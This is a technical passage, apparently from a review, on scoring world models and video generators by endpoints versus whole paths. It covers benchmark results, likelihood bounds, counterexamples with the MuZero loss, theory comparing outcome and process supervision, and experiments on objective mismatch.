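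This gap is weaker evidence of wrong-path success than *VIPER* gives, because it compares averages over questions and doesn't show how many individual videos had a right ending and a wrong process. The static questions can also concern the start of the video, and the dynamic ones may be harder. Showing the judge more frames reduced the average gap from 12.0 points at two frames per second to 9.8 at eight. More frames had the opposite effect in *VIPER*, probably because there they give the judge more chances to find a fault, whereas here they help it answer questions about the order of events.

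Other benchmarks now score the process too. *MME-CoF-Pro* (2026) checks each key step a task requires, and *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) scores the process and the final result separately.

*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, August 2026) provides the most useful results on later generators. Its 27 tasks include driving a toy car through a maze and folding flat tiles into a solid. Each video gets a completeness score of 1 for reaching the goal, 0.5 for partial progress or 0 for failure. A separate checklist covers the rules, such as not driving through walls. A video counts as a strict success only if it scores 1 for completeness and breaks no rules.

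| Generator | Average completeness | Strict success |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 70.5 | 14.0% |
| Kling 3.0 | 63.0 | 9.5% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 56.5 | 12.1% |
| Sora 2 | 52.2 | 6.2% |
| Veo 3.1 | 46.9 | 5.3% |

People who attempted the same tasks succeeded 97.1% of the time, though they could answer by drawing on the image or describing the solution aloud.

The two columns give a lower limit on how often the best generators reach the goal while breaking a rule on the checklist. The difference between the columns is not the rate of wrong-path success, because videos can earn partial credit for completeness. To average 70.5, Seedance 2.0 must have earned full completeness on at least 41% of its videos, even if all the others earned half credit. Only 14% were both complete and free of violations, so at least 27% reached the goal while breaking a rule. The same calculation gives at least 16% for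 Kling 3.0. Not every violation is a wrong path, because the checklists also cover things like changes to the background.

He and colleagues describe videos in which the generator alters the scene directly to produce the goal, skipping the required steps. They also examined four open models that start from noise and refine the video over many rounds. Between one inspected round and the next, a wrong solution became right less than 1% of the time, while up to 25% of solutions changed from one wrong version to another. Later rounds therefore mostly polished the solution that had appeared early on, whether it was right or wrong.

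### How far to trust these rates

All of these benchmarks rely at least partly on AI judges, which make mistakes. In *VIPER*, GPT-5 generally agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time when it had a detailed rubric, but only about 60% without one. Judging errors of 10 points in opposite directions on the two scores could produce a 20-point difference between them. This could explain HunyuanVideo-1.5's result but not Veo 3.1's.

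Other judges did worse. In *VGI-Bench*, the main judge agreed with people on 73% of comparisons between two videos, and one alternative agreed on only 48%. When Wu and colleagues' judge compared two videos directly, it was right 89% of the time if people saw a large difference in quality, but only 48% if they saw a small one.

*V-ReasonBench* scores only the last frame, despite the mouse and cradle examples, partly because middle frames are hard to judge. Luo, Zhao and colleagues argue that AI judges can confuse the order of events or imagine missing steps, and that labelling every step by hand costs too much. They prefer tasks in which any error in the process leads to a wrong final state, and their 13 tasks include neither the maze nor the cradle. Their automatic verdicts agreed with human verdicts on the last frame 97% of the time.

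This is a good solution where such tasks exist. If the generator has to draw a line through a maze, the last frame shows the whole route, whereas a toy car moving through the maze leaves no trace. But few tasks leave the whole process visible in the last frame. Even in a sum, one of the benchmark's own tasks, a generator can show several wrong digits before it shows the right answer.

Li and colleagues chose their pilot tasks because the process was crucial to the answer, and He and colleagues kept only tasks where a correct final state is not enough. This selection also means we can't infer from their rates how common wrong-path success is in ordinary use.

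On a broader benchmark, by contrast, most generators scored lower for reaching the goal than for following the rules. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (Luo, Liu et al., 2026) tested six generators in September 2026 on 38 kinds of task, from sudoku to social customs, with scores from 1 to 5. Sora 2 scored 3.79 for following implicit rules but only 2.98 for reaching the goal in the last frame. Veo 3.1 scored 3.95 and 3.05. Only the weakest generator, Wan 2.2, did better on the goal than on the rules.

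These results don't contradict *VIPER*, because a video in which almost nothing happens can follow every rule and still miss the goal. Averages on two different scales also can't show how often a right ending and a broken rule occur in the same video. But the results are a good reason not to assume that reaching the right endpoint is always easier than following the rules.

The most important objection is that the *VIPER* maze prompt includes the endpoint, whereas an action-conditioned world model has to predict it from a list of motor commands. The prompt specifies that the line finally reaches the red square, so the video generator has to generate a process that leads there. It can satisfy the most visible part of the request by producing the red square with a line attached. An action-conditioned model has less opportunity to get the endpoint right for the wrong reasons.

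*WorldReasonBench* is closer to prediction, because many of its prompts describe an event and ask what happens next, but it doesn't supply a sequence of actions or compare the video with a real recording. These studies show that video generators often reach the right endpoint by a wrong path on tasks that make this possible. They don't measure how often it happens in the action-conditioned models that robots use for planning.

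### Why a good likelihood can hide impossible paths

Trajectory likelihood would detect the wrong route, the wrong cooling speed and the wrong pump rate if the model gives probabilities and the recordings include the intermediate steps. It is much less effective at detecting impossible rollouts, because it measures the probability that the model assigns to real paths, and impossible rollouts never occur among those.

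Suppose a model tosses a fair coin at the start of each rollout. On heads, it samples a path from the real distribution $p$. On tails, it samples from a distribution $q$ of nonsense, in which the robot passes through walls on its way to the dock. The probability of any path $\tau$ is then

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \tfrac12\,p(\tau) + \tfrac12\,q(\tau) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,p(\tau),$$

and taking negative logarithms gives

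$$-\log p_\theta(\tau) \;\le\; -\log p(\tau) + \log 2.$$

Half of the model's rollouts are impossible, but all of its rollouts end at the dock, so its endpoint score is perfect. Its log-likelihood is also at most 0.69 nats per trajectory below a perfect model's, however long the trajectory and however unrealistic the impossible rollouts.

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge made this argument about image generators in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2016). In their version, 99% of the samples are noise, yet this lowers the log-likelihood by at most $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats per image.

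The extra loss is so low because the model incurs it only once. Under teacher forcing, one real step is enough to establish that the coin came up heads, because the nonsense would have looked different. The model's later predictions are then perfect, so the extra loss averages 0.007 nats per step over a 100-step trip.

A model that tossed a new coin at every step would do far worse, losing 0.69 nats each time, or 69 nats over the same trip. But small risks at each step reduce the log-likelihood only slightly. If a model gives every step a 1% chance of going through a wall, it loses 1 nat per 100-step trip, yet 63% of its rollouts will go through a wall at least once.

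We can calculate the least that impossible rollouts must cost. Let $a$ be the share of the model's rollouts that are impossible. The event "the path is possible" has a probability of 1 in the real world and $1-a$ under the model. The divergence for this event is $-\log(1-a)$, and by the data-processing inequality the path divergence is at least as large:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\theta) \ge -\log(1-a), \qquad\text{or}\qquad a \le 1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}.$$

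| Impossible rollouts | Minimum extra loss per path (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 2.3 |
| 99% | 4.6 |

A very small path divergence guarantees that impossible rollouts are rare. At 0.01 nats, they make up at most about 1% of rollouts. But the evaluator measures only the log loss, which also includes the world's unknown entropy, so an extra 0.69 nats can easily go unnoticed.

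Comparing two models on the same recordings cancels the entropy, but small gains in predicting irrelevant detail can outweigh a difference of 0.69 nats. The comparison also wouldn't show that impossible paths caused the difference.

In *VIPER*, 23.3% of Sora 2's single videos met both conditions, but when it made eight attempts at each task, at least one succeeded on 58.6% of tasks. If a model gives valid paths one-eighth of its probability, in the right relative proportions, its extra log loss is at most $\log 8$, or 2.1 nats, even though seven in eight of its rollouts are wrong. The wrong rollouts may not matter if someone can pick out a valid one, but a planner that relies on a single rollout will usually get a wrong one.

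### Checking rollouts against the real rules

To find impossible paths, an evaluator has to sample rollouts from the model and check them against the real world. The best way is to run the real dynamics, or an exact simulator, from the same start with the same actions. If the world is deterministic, one run shows whether the path is right. If it is random, the simulator has to give the probability of each of the model's steps. If neither the real dynamics nor an exact simulator is available, the evaluator can check known rules, such as that robots don't pass through walls, or use an AI judge, as *VIPER* does.

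This check has the opposite weakness to likelihood. Suppose the robot takes each corridor half the time, and the model always predicts the left one. The model passes because every rollout is a trip the robot could make. But it gives no probability to half of the real trips, so its log loss on those is infinite. Likelihood measures the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\theta)$, which is infinite when the model gives no probability to something that happens. Checking rollouts is closer to measuring the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p)$, which is infinite when the model produces something that can't happen.

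In each of these cases, the robot always reaches the dock and the model always predicts that it will:

| Fault in the model | Endpoint accuracy | Likelihood of real paths | Rollouts checked against rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the right corridor when the steering always goes left | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it unless the rules include the steering |
| Sends half its rollouts through walls and is otherwise perfect | Misses it | Adds at most 0.69 nats per path | Detects it |
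| Predicts only one of two corridors that the robot uses | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it |
| Reverses the 90% and 10% chances of the two corridors | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it |

An exact simulator would also reveal the first fault, because the robot would never go right in it. It would reveal the last two if the evaluator compared how often the robot took each corridor in the model and in the simulator. A list of rules covers only what its author thought to include, and most authors would think of walls before the steering.

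## Can an outcome-only score prefer a false model to the true one?

So far, models that reach the right endpoint by a wrong path have received perfect endpoint scores, tying with the true model. A score based only on outcomes can also rank a false model above the true one. Jiang constructs such a case for a popular training loss. In another of his examples, a false model and the true one tie on almost any realistic amount of data, but a planner that uses the false model fails completely.

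The loss is named after MuZero, a 2020 DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model. To compute the loss, the evaluator starts the model being tested from a recorded state and feeds it the recorded actions. The model samples a rollout and predicts the reward at each step, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and real rewards. The predicted states are not compared with the real ones. In both of Jiang's examples only the last step earns a reward, so the loss is an endpoint score.

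### A false model with half the loss

In an office-robot version of the random example, the robot collects a parcel and then turns left or right to deliver it. A random half of the parcels are labeled for the left desk and the rest for the right, and the robot can read the label before it turns. The false model predicts that every label is blank, and that a parcel with a blank label earns half a point whichever way the robot turns.

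| Label | Reward for left | Reward for right | Real probability | Probability in the false model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left desk | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blank | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Right desk | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the recorded data, the robot turned at random. On trips where it turned left, the real reward was 1 or 0 with equal probability. The true model samples its own label independently of the real one, so it also predicts 1 or 0 with equal probability. Its prediction differs from the reward on half of all trips, so its expected squared loss is 1/2. The false model always predicts 1/2, so it is always off by 1/2 and its squared loss is 1/4. An evaluator using this score would therefore choose the false model, and more data would make the evaluator more confident in that choice.

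If $X$ is the real reward and $\hat X$ is an independent sample from the model, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat X - X)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}\hat X - \mathbb{E}X\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat X).$$

$\mathrm{Var}(X)$ measures the world's randomness and is the same for every model. $\mathrm{Var}(\hat X)$ penalizes the model for being random, as squared distance did with the robot's two corridors. Both variances are 1/4 for the true model, but $\mathrm{Var}(\hat X)$ is 0 for the false model.

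A robot that reads the labels scores 1 point on every trip, but the false model assigns this policy a value of 1/2 because a blank label gives the robot nothing to read. If another job yielded 0.6 points, a planner using the false model would choose it and lose 0.4 points per trip.

Jiang answers the objection that blank labels never occur in the data by giving them a small real probability. If 10% of real parcels had blank labels, the true model's loss would be 0.45 and the false model's 0.225, so the false model would still score better.

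### What a correction can and can't do

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the model is stochastic, minimizing a family of losses that includes MuZero's selects models with too little variance, even if the data cover the states and actions well. *λ-models* (2023) had already shown that learning a model and a value function together, as MuZero does, gives a biased result even when the candidate models include the true environment.

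Averaging several rollouts before comparing them with the real reward shrinks the bias but doesn't remove it. With 32 rollouts, the true model's loss is $1/4 + 1/128$, or 0.258, still worse than 0.25. Voelcker and colleagues instead draw at least two samples from the model, estimate their variance and subtract it from the loss. On small randomly generated problems, the corrected loss reliably gave the lowest error in predicted value, except where the environment was nearly deterministic. In simulated robot control, it clearly helped a MuZero-style learner on humanoid tasks and made less difference on dog tasks.

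Most MuZero-style systems avoid the bias by using a deterministic model, which has no variance to penalize. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under some continuity conditions, a deterministic model can predict the correct expected value one step ahead even in a random world. But this result holds for a given value function, which belongs to a particular policy. The blank-label model is deterministic and predicts the correct expected reward for a robot that turns at random, so it is wrong only for a robot that reads the labels.

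The correction produces a tie for the same reason. Both models predict an average reward of 1/2 for either turn, so both now have a loss of 1/4, all of it from the world's randomness.

Log loss on the reward would do better here, since the false model predicts a reward of exactly 1/2, which never occurs. But if the false model is changed so that a blank parcel earns 1 or 0 at random, it gives the correct distribution of rewards for each turn, and both models have an outcome log loss of 0.69 nats per trip. A proper score of the outcome can't favor a false model over the true one on average, but it can give both the same score. The log loss of the whole path distinguishes them on the first trip, because the false model assigns zero probability to the label the robot saw.

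Jiang attributes the problem to the test being open-loop. Running the label-reading policy would give a score of 1 in the real building and 1/2 in the model. These are still outcome scores, so the choice of policy can matter as much as the choice between scoring the path and scoring the endpoint. Jiang also cites 2023 work suggesting that the MuZero loss may be justified for linear systems with Gaussian noise.

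### One sequence in a million

An outcome score can miss a serious error even in a deterministic world. Jiang's example has two actions, L and R, and we can set the horizon at 20 steps. Each state has a name made of Ls and Rs. In the real world, every action leads to the state whose name is all Ls, so only one state is reachable at each step. At the last step, L earns 1 and R earns 0.

The false model predicts a branching world in which each action adds its letter to the state's name. After ten steps, there are 1,024 possible states, one for each history. The final reward is again 1 for L and 0 for R, except that a robot that has chosen R at every step gets 100.

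The two models predict the same outcome for every sequence except 20 Rs in a row, which random actions produce with probability $1/2^{20}$, or one in 1,048,576. A dataset of 10,000 random trajectories has about a 1% chance of including that sequence, and a dataset of a million has a 61% chance. At 40 steps, the corresponding sequence would occur once in about 1.1 trillion trajectories. With unlimited data the true model would score better, but the false model's expected loss is only $100^2/2^{20}$, or less than 0.01.

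The log loss on states shows almost immediately that the false model is wrong. The first time the robot chooses R before the last step, the model assigns probability 1 to the next state's name ending in R, but it ends in L. The real state therefore had a predicted probability of zero, which makes the log loss infinite. Half of all random trajectories reveal the error at the first action. Only one in 524,288 does not reveal the error, because it has no R among its first 19 actions.

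The model predicts 100 for the all-R sequence and at most 1 for any other, so an exact planner will choose all Rs. It will earn 0, when any sequence ending in L would have earned 1. Averaged over random actions, the model's predicted return is 0.5001, almost exactly the true 0.5. But the planner picks the sequence with the highest predicted return, so it will choose one with a large overestimate however rarely random actions would produce it.

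The planner has to find the sequence. The image-based planner described at the start evaluates 9,000 candidates, so it would have less than a 1% chance of trying the sequence by luck. Sequences that are almost all Rs get no extra reward that could guide the search. An exhaustive search would find the sequence every time, so in this world the stronger planner gets the worse result.

### Covering states and covering sequences

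Jiang's coverage constant $C$, which appeared in the guarantees for log loss, compares visits to single combinations of state and action. A stricter measure compares whole trajectories. With $d^\pi$ for probabilities under a new policy $\pi$ and $d^D$ for probabilities under the policy that collected the data, the two are

$$C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{d^D_h(s,a)}, \qquad C_{\text{traj}} = \max_{\tau} \frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{d^D(\tau)}.$$

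$C_{\text{traj}}$ is never smaller than $C_{\text{sa}}$. At each step in the real chain, the random data contain R half the time and the all-R policy always chooses R, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2. The full sequence of R's is $2^{20}$ times as likely under the all-R policy as in the random data, so $C_{\text{traj}}$ is 1,048,576.

In the chain, $C_{\text{sa}}$ stays at 2, but every extra step doubles the amount of data needed with the MuZero loss. The MuZero loss therefore can't have a guarantee based on $C_{\text{sa}}$, unlike log loss.

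Jiang anticipates the objection that the data barely cover the branching world. One reply is that maximum likelihood works with the same data. Another is that the model could keep its branches in its own hidden state while the real world has just one observable state per step, so the data would cover every real state.

That second reply creates a problem for path scoring. If such a model also predicts the observable states correctly, its log loss on them is perfect, and its error shows up only in the reward after 20 Rs. Path likelihood works better than the outcome score in the original example because the model's mistake there is in states that the evaluator records.

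Jiang acknowledges that the example also fails if we measure coverage by the states the policy visits in the model instead of in the real world. Under the all-R policy, the branching model visits states that no recording contains, so the coverage ratio is infinite. An infinite ratio is a useful warning sign, because the evaluator can always run a plan in the model and check whether the predicted states resemble recorded ones.

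### When outcome labels are enough

These counterexamples leave open how much can be learned from outcomes alone. Theorists have studied a related problem in reinforcement learning, largely because of language models that reason step by step. They compare process supervision, which gives the learner a reward label for each step, with outcome supervision, which gives it one label for the whole trajectory. The learner sees every recorded state and action in both cases, so outcome supervision withholds only the step rewards. A world model has to predict the path itself, so these results apply to scoring world models only by analogy.

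Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that outcome labels are statistically no harder to learn from than step labels, up to factors polynomial in the horizon. The learner has $n$ independent trajectories from one policy, each with its total reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It fits a step-by-step reward function $\hat r$ to these totals by least squares, choosing from a finite set $\mathcal{R}$ that includes the true one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the value of every policy $\pi$ under $\hat r$ differs from its true value by at most a constant times

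$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The bound contains $C_{\text{sa}}$ and not $C_{\text{traj}}$. This is surprising because step-reward errors could cancel along the recorded trajectories and stop cancelling under a new policy. The errors in the pump example cancelled along the recorded trajectories in this way.

The proof uses the Markov property: what follows a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Suppose two routes lead into a doorway and two lead out, and the learned rewards are 1 too high on one route in and 1 too low on the other. Each route in can be followed by either route out, so no errors on the way out can cancel both. Errors can cancel only if they are the same on every route in and opposite on every route out, such as 1 too high on the way in and 1 too low on the way out. Such errors are harmless to any policy that goes through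 the doorway.

The theorem doesn't conflict with Jiang's chain. In the chain, the reward function would have to assign rewards to the 40 real combinations of step and action. To give 100 points to 20 Rs, it would need an average of 5 points per R, and the error would be obvious immediately because ordinary trajectories contain about ten Rs. The branching model's error stays hidden because the MuZero loss allows the 100 points to be attached to a state that exists only in the model.

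The bound describes how the amount of data needed grows with the number of steps, and is not a practical estimate of how much to collect. With a million candidate reward functions, $C_{\text{sa}} = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and ignoring the unknown constant, the bound gives about 27 million trajectories for an error of 0.1 at 20 steps, which is more than $2^{20}$. At 40 steps, it gives 215 million, which is far less than $2^{40}$.

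*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) works out how many more trajectories are needed when only outcomes are observed. Each step earns between 0 and 1, so the total can reach $H$. Given function classes that can represent the true rewards and values, the paper's algorithm gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy using on the order of $H^4 C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, up to logarithmic factors. The paper also constructs problems with $C_{\text{sa}} \le 2$ where no algorithm can improve on $H^4/\varepsilon^2$. The known lower bound with step labels is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so having only outcomes adds one factor of the horizon.

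A similar result holds for a learner that gathers its own data. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove a bound of order $C_{\text{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$ times a measure of the size of the function classes. The total reward is again at most 1, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the coverage that the best possible dataset would give.

### When they are not

All of these positive results assume that the goal is a sum of step rewards. Many tasks succeed only if every step succeeds, so that the outcome is a product. For this case, Ren and Xie prove that any learner with $n$ recorded trajectories can be left with an expected shortfall of at least

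$$\tfrac14\big(1 - n\,2^{1-H}\big),$$

even with deterministic transitions and $C_{\text{sa}} \le 2$. Getting the shortfall below 1/8 therefore takes more than $2^{H-2}$ trajectories in the worst case, which is 262,144 at 20 steps.

A random guess opens a combination lock with 20 binary digits about once in a million tries, and a failure gives almost no information about which digits were wrong. If the lock clicked at each correct digit, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination.

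Ren and Xie measure the difficulty by the largest value of a ratio over all pairs of candidate reward functions. The ratio is the squared difference between the two functions, summed over the steps, divided by the squared difference between the outcomes they predict. Two combinations that differ in one digit disagree about that step on every attempt, but they disagree about the outcome on only two attempts in $2^{20}$, so the largest ratio is at least 524,288. If the outcome were the number of correct digits, the two combinations would disagree about it on every attempt, and the ratio for this pair would be 1. Ren and Xie recover polynomial bounds when the largest ratio and a similar one for planning are small and some regularity conditions hold.

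Information theory gives the same answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training on outcomes teaches a model about the steps when three conditions hold. Predicting the outcome must not be trivial, the model must predict it well, and the correctness of the steps must largely determine it. The lock fully meets the third condition but fails the first, because "it won't open" is almost always right. One random attempt supplies at most 0.000014 nats of information, and the combination contains 13.9 nats, so learning it takes about a million attempts. Wrong-path success fails the third condition, because the outcome is right whether or not the steps are.

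Learning from outcomes alone can take exponentially many episodes even when the horizon is short. Chen and colleagues construct problems with two steps and known transitions, in which the reward is a fixed function of a weighted sum of $d$ features. About $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough with step rewards, but with outcomes only, even getting within 0.1 of the best policy takes a number of episodes exponential in $d$. This is consistent with their polynomial bound because $C_{\text{cov}}$ can itself be exponentially large.

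The signal from an early step can also fade before the end, as it did with the cooling coffee. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, considers a binary outcome that depends only on the last state of a Markov chain. Suppose step $t$ is either good or bad, and $\Delta^2$ measures how much this changes the distribution of states just after it. If each later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta < 1$ of the difference, then telling good from bad, with error rates that add up to at most $\epsilon$, requires

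$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2}$$

outcomes, whenever $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ is at most 1. With $\eta = 0.9$, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a step 50 places before the end needs about 1,600 outcomes. At 100 places it needs 305,000, and at 150 places 59 million. If different states always lead to different successors, $\eta$ can be 1 and the signal doesn't have to fade.

According to Emadi, the theorem of Jia and colleagues doesn't apply in this setting because coverage gets exponentially worse as the horizon grows. Jia and colleagues themselves note a related limit. When a language model's state is all the text so far, each state contains its whole history, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ becomes essentially the same as $C_{\text{traj}}$.

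Step labels don't fully solve the problem either, because small risks at each step add up, as with the model that had a 1% chance per step of going through a wall. Emadi therefore warns that a learner that maximizes the sum of step scores can end up with chains that are mostly correct but still fail.

### Learning when the path is hidden

*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) studies a closer analogy to world models, because the learner may not see the path. A generator produces $M$ random bits, each depending on a prompt and the bits before it. Two learners differ only in their training data. One sees complete paths, and the other sees only the prompt and the last bit. Both must predict the probability of the last bit, and both get an endpoint score, the extra log loss on that bit alone.

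Complete paths can't hurt, since a learner is free to ignore them. For any set of candidate generators that includes the true one, the numbers of examples needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ satisfy

$$m_{\text{endpoint}}(\varepsilon) \le C\,\frac{M}{\varepsilon}\big(1 + m_{\text{path}}(c\,\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $C$ and $c$ are constants and the learner succeeds with probability 2/3. For some sets of candidates, the factor $M/\varepsilon$ is unavoidable. With 100 steps and an error of 0.01 nats, it is 10,000.

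The pattern is simpler in the deterministic version of the problem, which *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) also studies. According to Doron-Arad and colleagues, earlier work found that the number of complete paths needed doesn't grow with $M$, whereas the number of endpoints needed can grow linearly with $M$.

Doron-Arad and colleagues also analyze a simple random generator that computes each bit's probability from the last $d$ bits with a logistic function. At $M = d^2$, about $d/\varepsilon$ paths are enough, but learning from endpoints takes about $d^2/\varepsilon$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. The difference in computing time is more serious. A learner with complete paths can finish in polynomial time, but with endpoints alone, no polynomial-time method works for all $M \le d$, even at a fixed accuracy, assuming that learning parity with noise is hard. This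 standard problem in cryptography is to find a hidden set of bits from unreliable reports of whether their sum is odd.

The generator takes no actions, so the problem of a planner changing its policy doesn't arise. But choosing the world model with the best score is also a form of learning, and in this setting a developer who cares only about the endpoint should still fit the whole path if recordings of it exist. This argument holds only if at least one candidate model gets the whole path right.

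## When is the endpoint the better test?

No model of a real building or robot gets the whole path right, although the case for fitting the whole path assumed that at least one candidate would. The choice of score therefore determines which errors count. Path likelihood counts any error that lowers the probability of the recording, even one about something nobody needs to know. An endpoint score ignores errors that don't affect the last step, which is what a user who needs only the result should want.

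Suppose a developer has two models of the office robot. The first has learned how the corridor lights flicker, which saves 0.1 nats per step, or 10 nats over a 100-step trip. It can't predict whether the battery will last, so it assigns arrival a probability of 0.5. The second doesn't model the flicker but uses the battery gauge, and it assigns a probability of 0.99 to the actual outcome at the dock, which saves only 0.68 nats. Path likelihood favors the first model by 9.3 nats per trip, and more data will not change the ranking. Endpoint log loss favors the second, which is the better model for deciding whether to send the robot out. The developer could also leave the lights out of the state, but only if they knew in advance that the lights were irrelevant.

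Averaging over a path can also dilute a late failure. If a model tracks a robot perfectly for 95 steps and is then 10 metres off for the last five, its average displacement error is 0.5 metres and its final displacement error is 10 metres. *Beyond Myopic World Models* reports only endpoint error for this reason. Plotting error against horizon would also reveal the failure, so the problem is more with averaging than with evaluating the whole path.

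Sometimes there is no choice. A courier firm that logs only departures, instructions and deliveries has no paths to score.

### Training a model on endpoints

The Direct Prediction World Model (DPWM), from August 2026, takes a starting observation and a whole sequence of actions and predicts the endpoint in one pass. An encoder $E$ turns the starting observation $o_t$ into a code. A Transformer $\phi$ reads all the actions together and compresses them into a single vector. A third network, $g$, combines the two into a code for the endpoint, and a decoder $D$ turns that code into a predicted observation. For each training example, the procedure draws a horizon $K$ between 1 and a maximum, usually 100, and minimizes

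$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert D\big(g(E(o_t),\,\phi(a_{t:t+K-1}))\big) - o_{t+K}\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

The model never takes its own predictions as input, so its errors can't compound. But it is harder to train, because it has to learn the effect of 100 actions instead of one.

The developers' main argument concerns which transitions a model should learn most accurately. In a world with a sensitivity of 1.1, where each step multiplies existing errors by 1.1, an error at the first of 100 steps is about 12,500 times larger by the end of a rollout, while an error at the last step doesn't grow. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the first error has almost vanished by the end. One-step training weights the two errors equally in both worlds, while endpoint training weights each by its effect on the endpoint.

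The developers tested DPWM on four simulated bodies. One rival was MoSim, the physics-based model from the *SmallWorlds* comparison. The other was ADM, a recurrent model that its own developers trained on horizons of up to three steps. These are the squared errors for the humanoid, on data from a trained walking policy with some random actions mixed in:

| Model | 1 step | 16 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
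|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPWM | 0.28 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| MoSim | 0.69 | 9.3 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| ADM | 0.39 | 28.5 | 49.5 | 51.0 |

DPWM didn't win every comparison. On a simulated cheetah taking random actions, its error at 200 steps was 0.51, while MoSim's was 0.32. DPWM's training loss was also the same quantity as the test score, which gave it an advantage.

A control experiment separated the loss from the architecture. The researchers retrained ADM on endpoints up to 100 steps away, leaving its design alone, and measured all the errors in rescaled units:

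| Model | Longest training horizon | 1 step | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 3 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| ADM | 100 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| DPWM | 100 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The new loss closed 93% of the gap between ADM and DPWM at 100 steps, so the architecture accounted for little of it. The new loss also made ADM's one-step error about two and a half times worse. A developer choosing between the two versions of ADM by one-step error would have picked the one that was much worse at 100 steps.

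The method and its tests assume a deterministic world. In a random one, squared error would again favor a prediction midway between the robot's two corridors, although the same design could in principle output a distribution. The researchers did not test planning, so it is unknown whether the lower errors lead to better actions. A version trained on horizons of up to 50 steps also got rapidly worse beyond 50.

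DPWM can produce a whole path through one query per step, but its predictions are independent, so it could place the robot in the left corridor at step 40 and the right corridor at step 41. In the video game Pong, however, the frames it generated this way stayed close to the real ones.

These results are weaker evidence for ignoring the path than they seem. If the procedure draws $K$ uniformly, the expected loss is the average squared distance over all steps of the path, with each state predicted directly from the start. DPWM therefore learns from intermediate states as well as final ones. The experiments support training on long-range predictions instead of single steps, but don't test whether the intermediate states can be left out.

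### Better predictions and worse plans

Endpoint scores have a stronger claim if path scores put models in the wrong order for planning. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this problem its name. Developers trained a world model to maximize the likelihood of the next state, then used it to maximize reward, and assumed that progress on the first would bring progress on the second. To test the assumption, the researchers trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a simulated runner called half-cheetah. They then correlated each model's log-likelihood with the reward a planner earned by using it:

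| Data used to compute likelihood | Cart and pole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert trajectories | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Trajectories collected while learning | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

On trajectories of equal length, trajectory likelihood ranks models in the same order as average one-step likelihood, so it has this problem too. Part of the mismatch arises because the samples from the whole state space overlap little with the states a planner visits. An endpoint score computed on those samples would be affected in the same way.

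In a second experiment, Lambert and colleagues took a cart-and-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood slightly improved. The altered model led to nearly the same plans except around one moment, where a small difference was enough to spoil the control. This doesn't contradict the guarantees for a small path divergence, since a planner compares many actions that aren't in the recorded data.

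The researchers also tried giving more weight in training to transitions near an expert's trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good trajectory before learning the model. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the remedies proposed by then and still described the best way to learn the model as unresolved.

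*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026), an independent reproduction of LeWorldModel, gives a more extreme case. LeWorldModel is a world model that predicts in a learned code. Singh compared three trained versions on its simplest task, in which a dot has to move around two rooms joined by a door. Their one-step errors are relative to a forecast that nothing moves, which would score 1. The near and far goals are the dot's positions 25 and 100 frames later in a recording.

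| Version | One-step error | Near goals reached | Far goals, 50 steps allowed | Far goals, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original developers' release | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Success rose as the error fell for near goals, but for far goals the least accurate version was by far the best. With 50 steps allowed, the two more accurate versions overshot and finished farther from the goal, on average, than random actions did. Singh suggests that a sharper model may push the planner toward extreme actions but did not test this.

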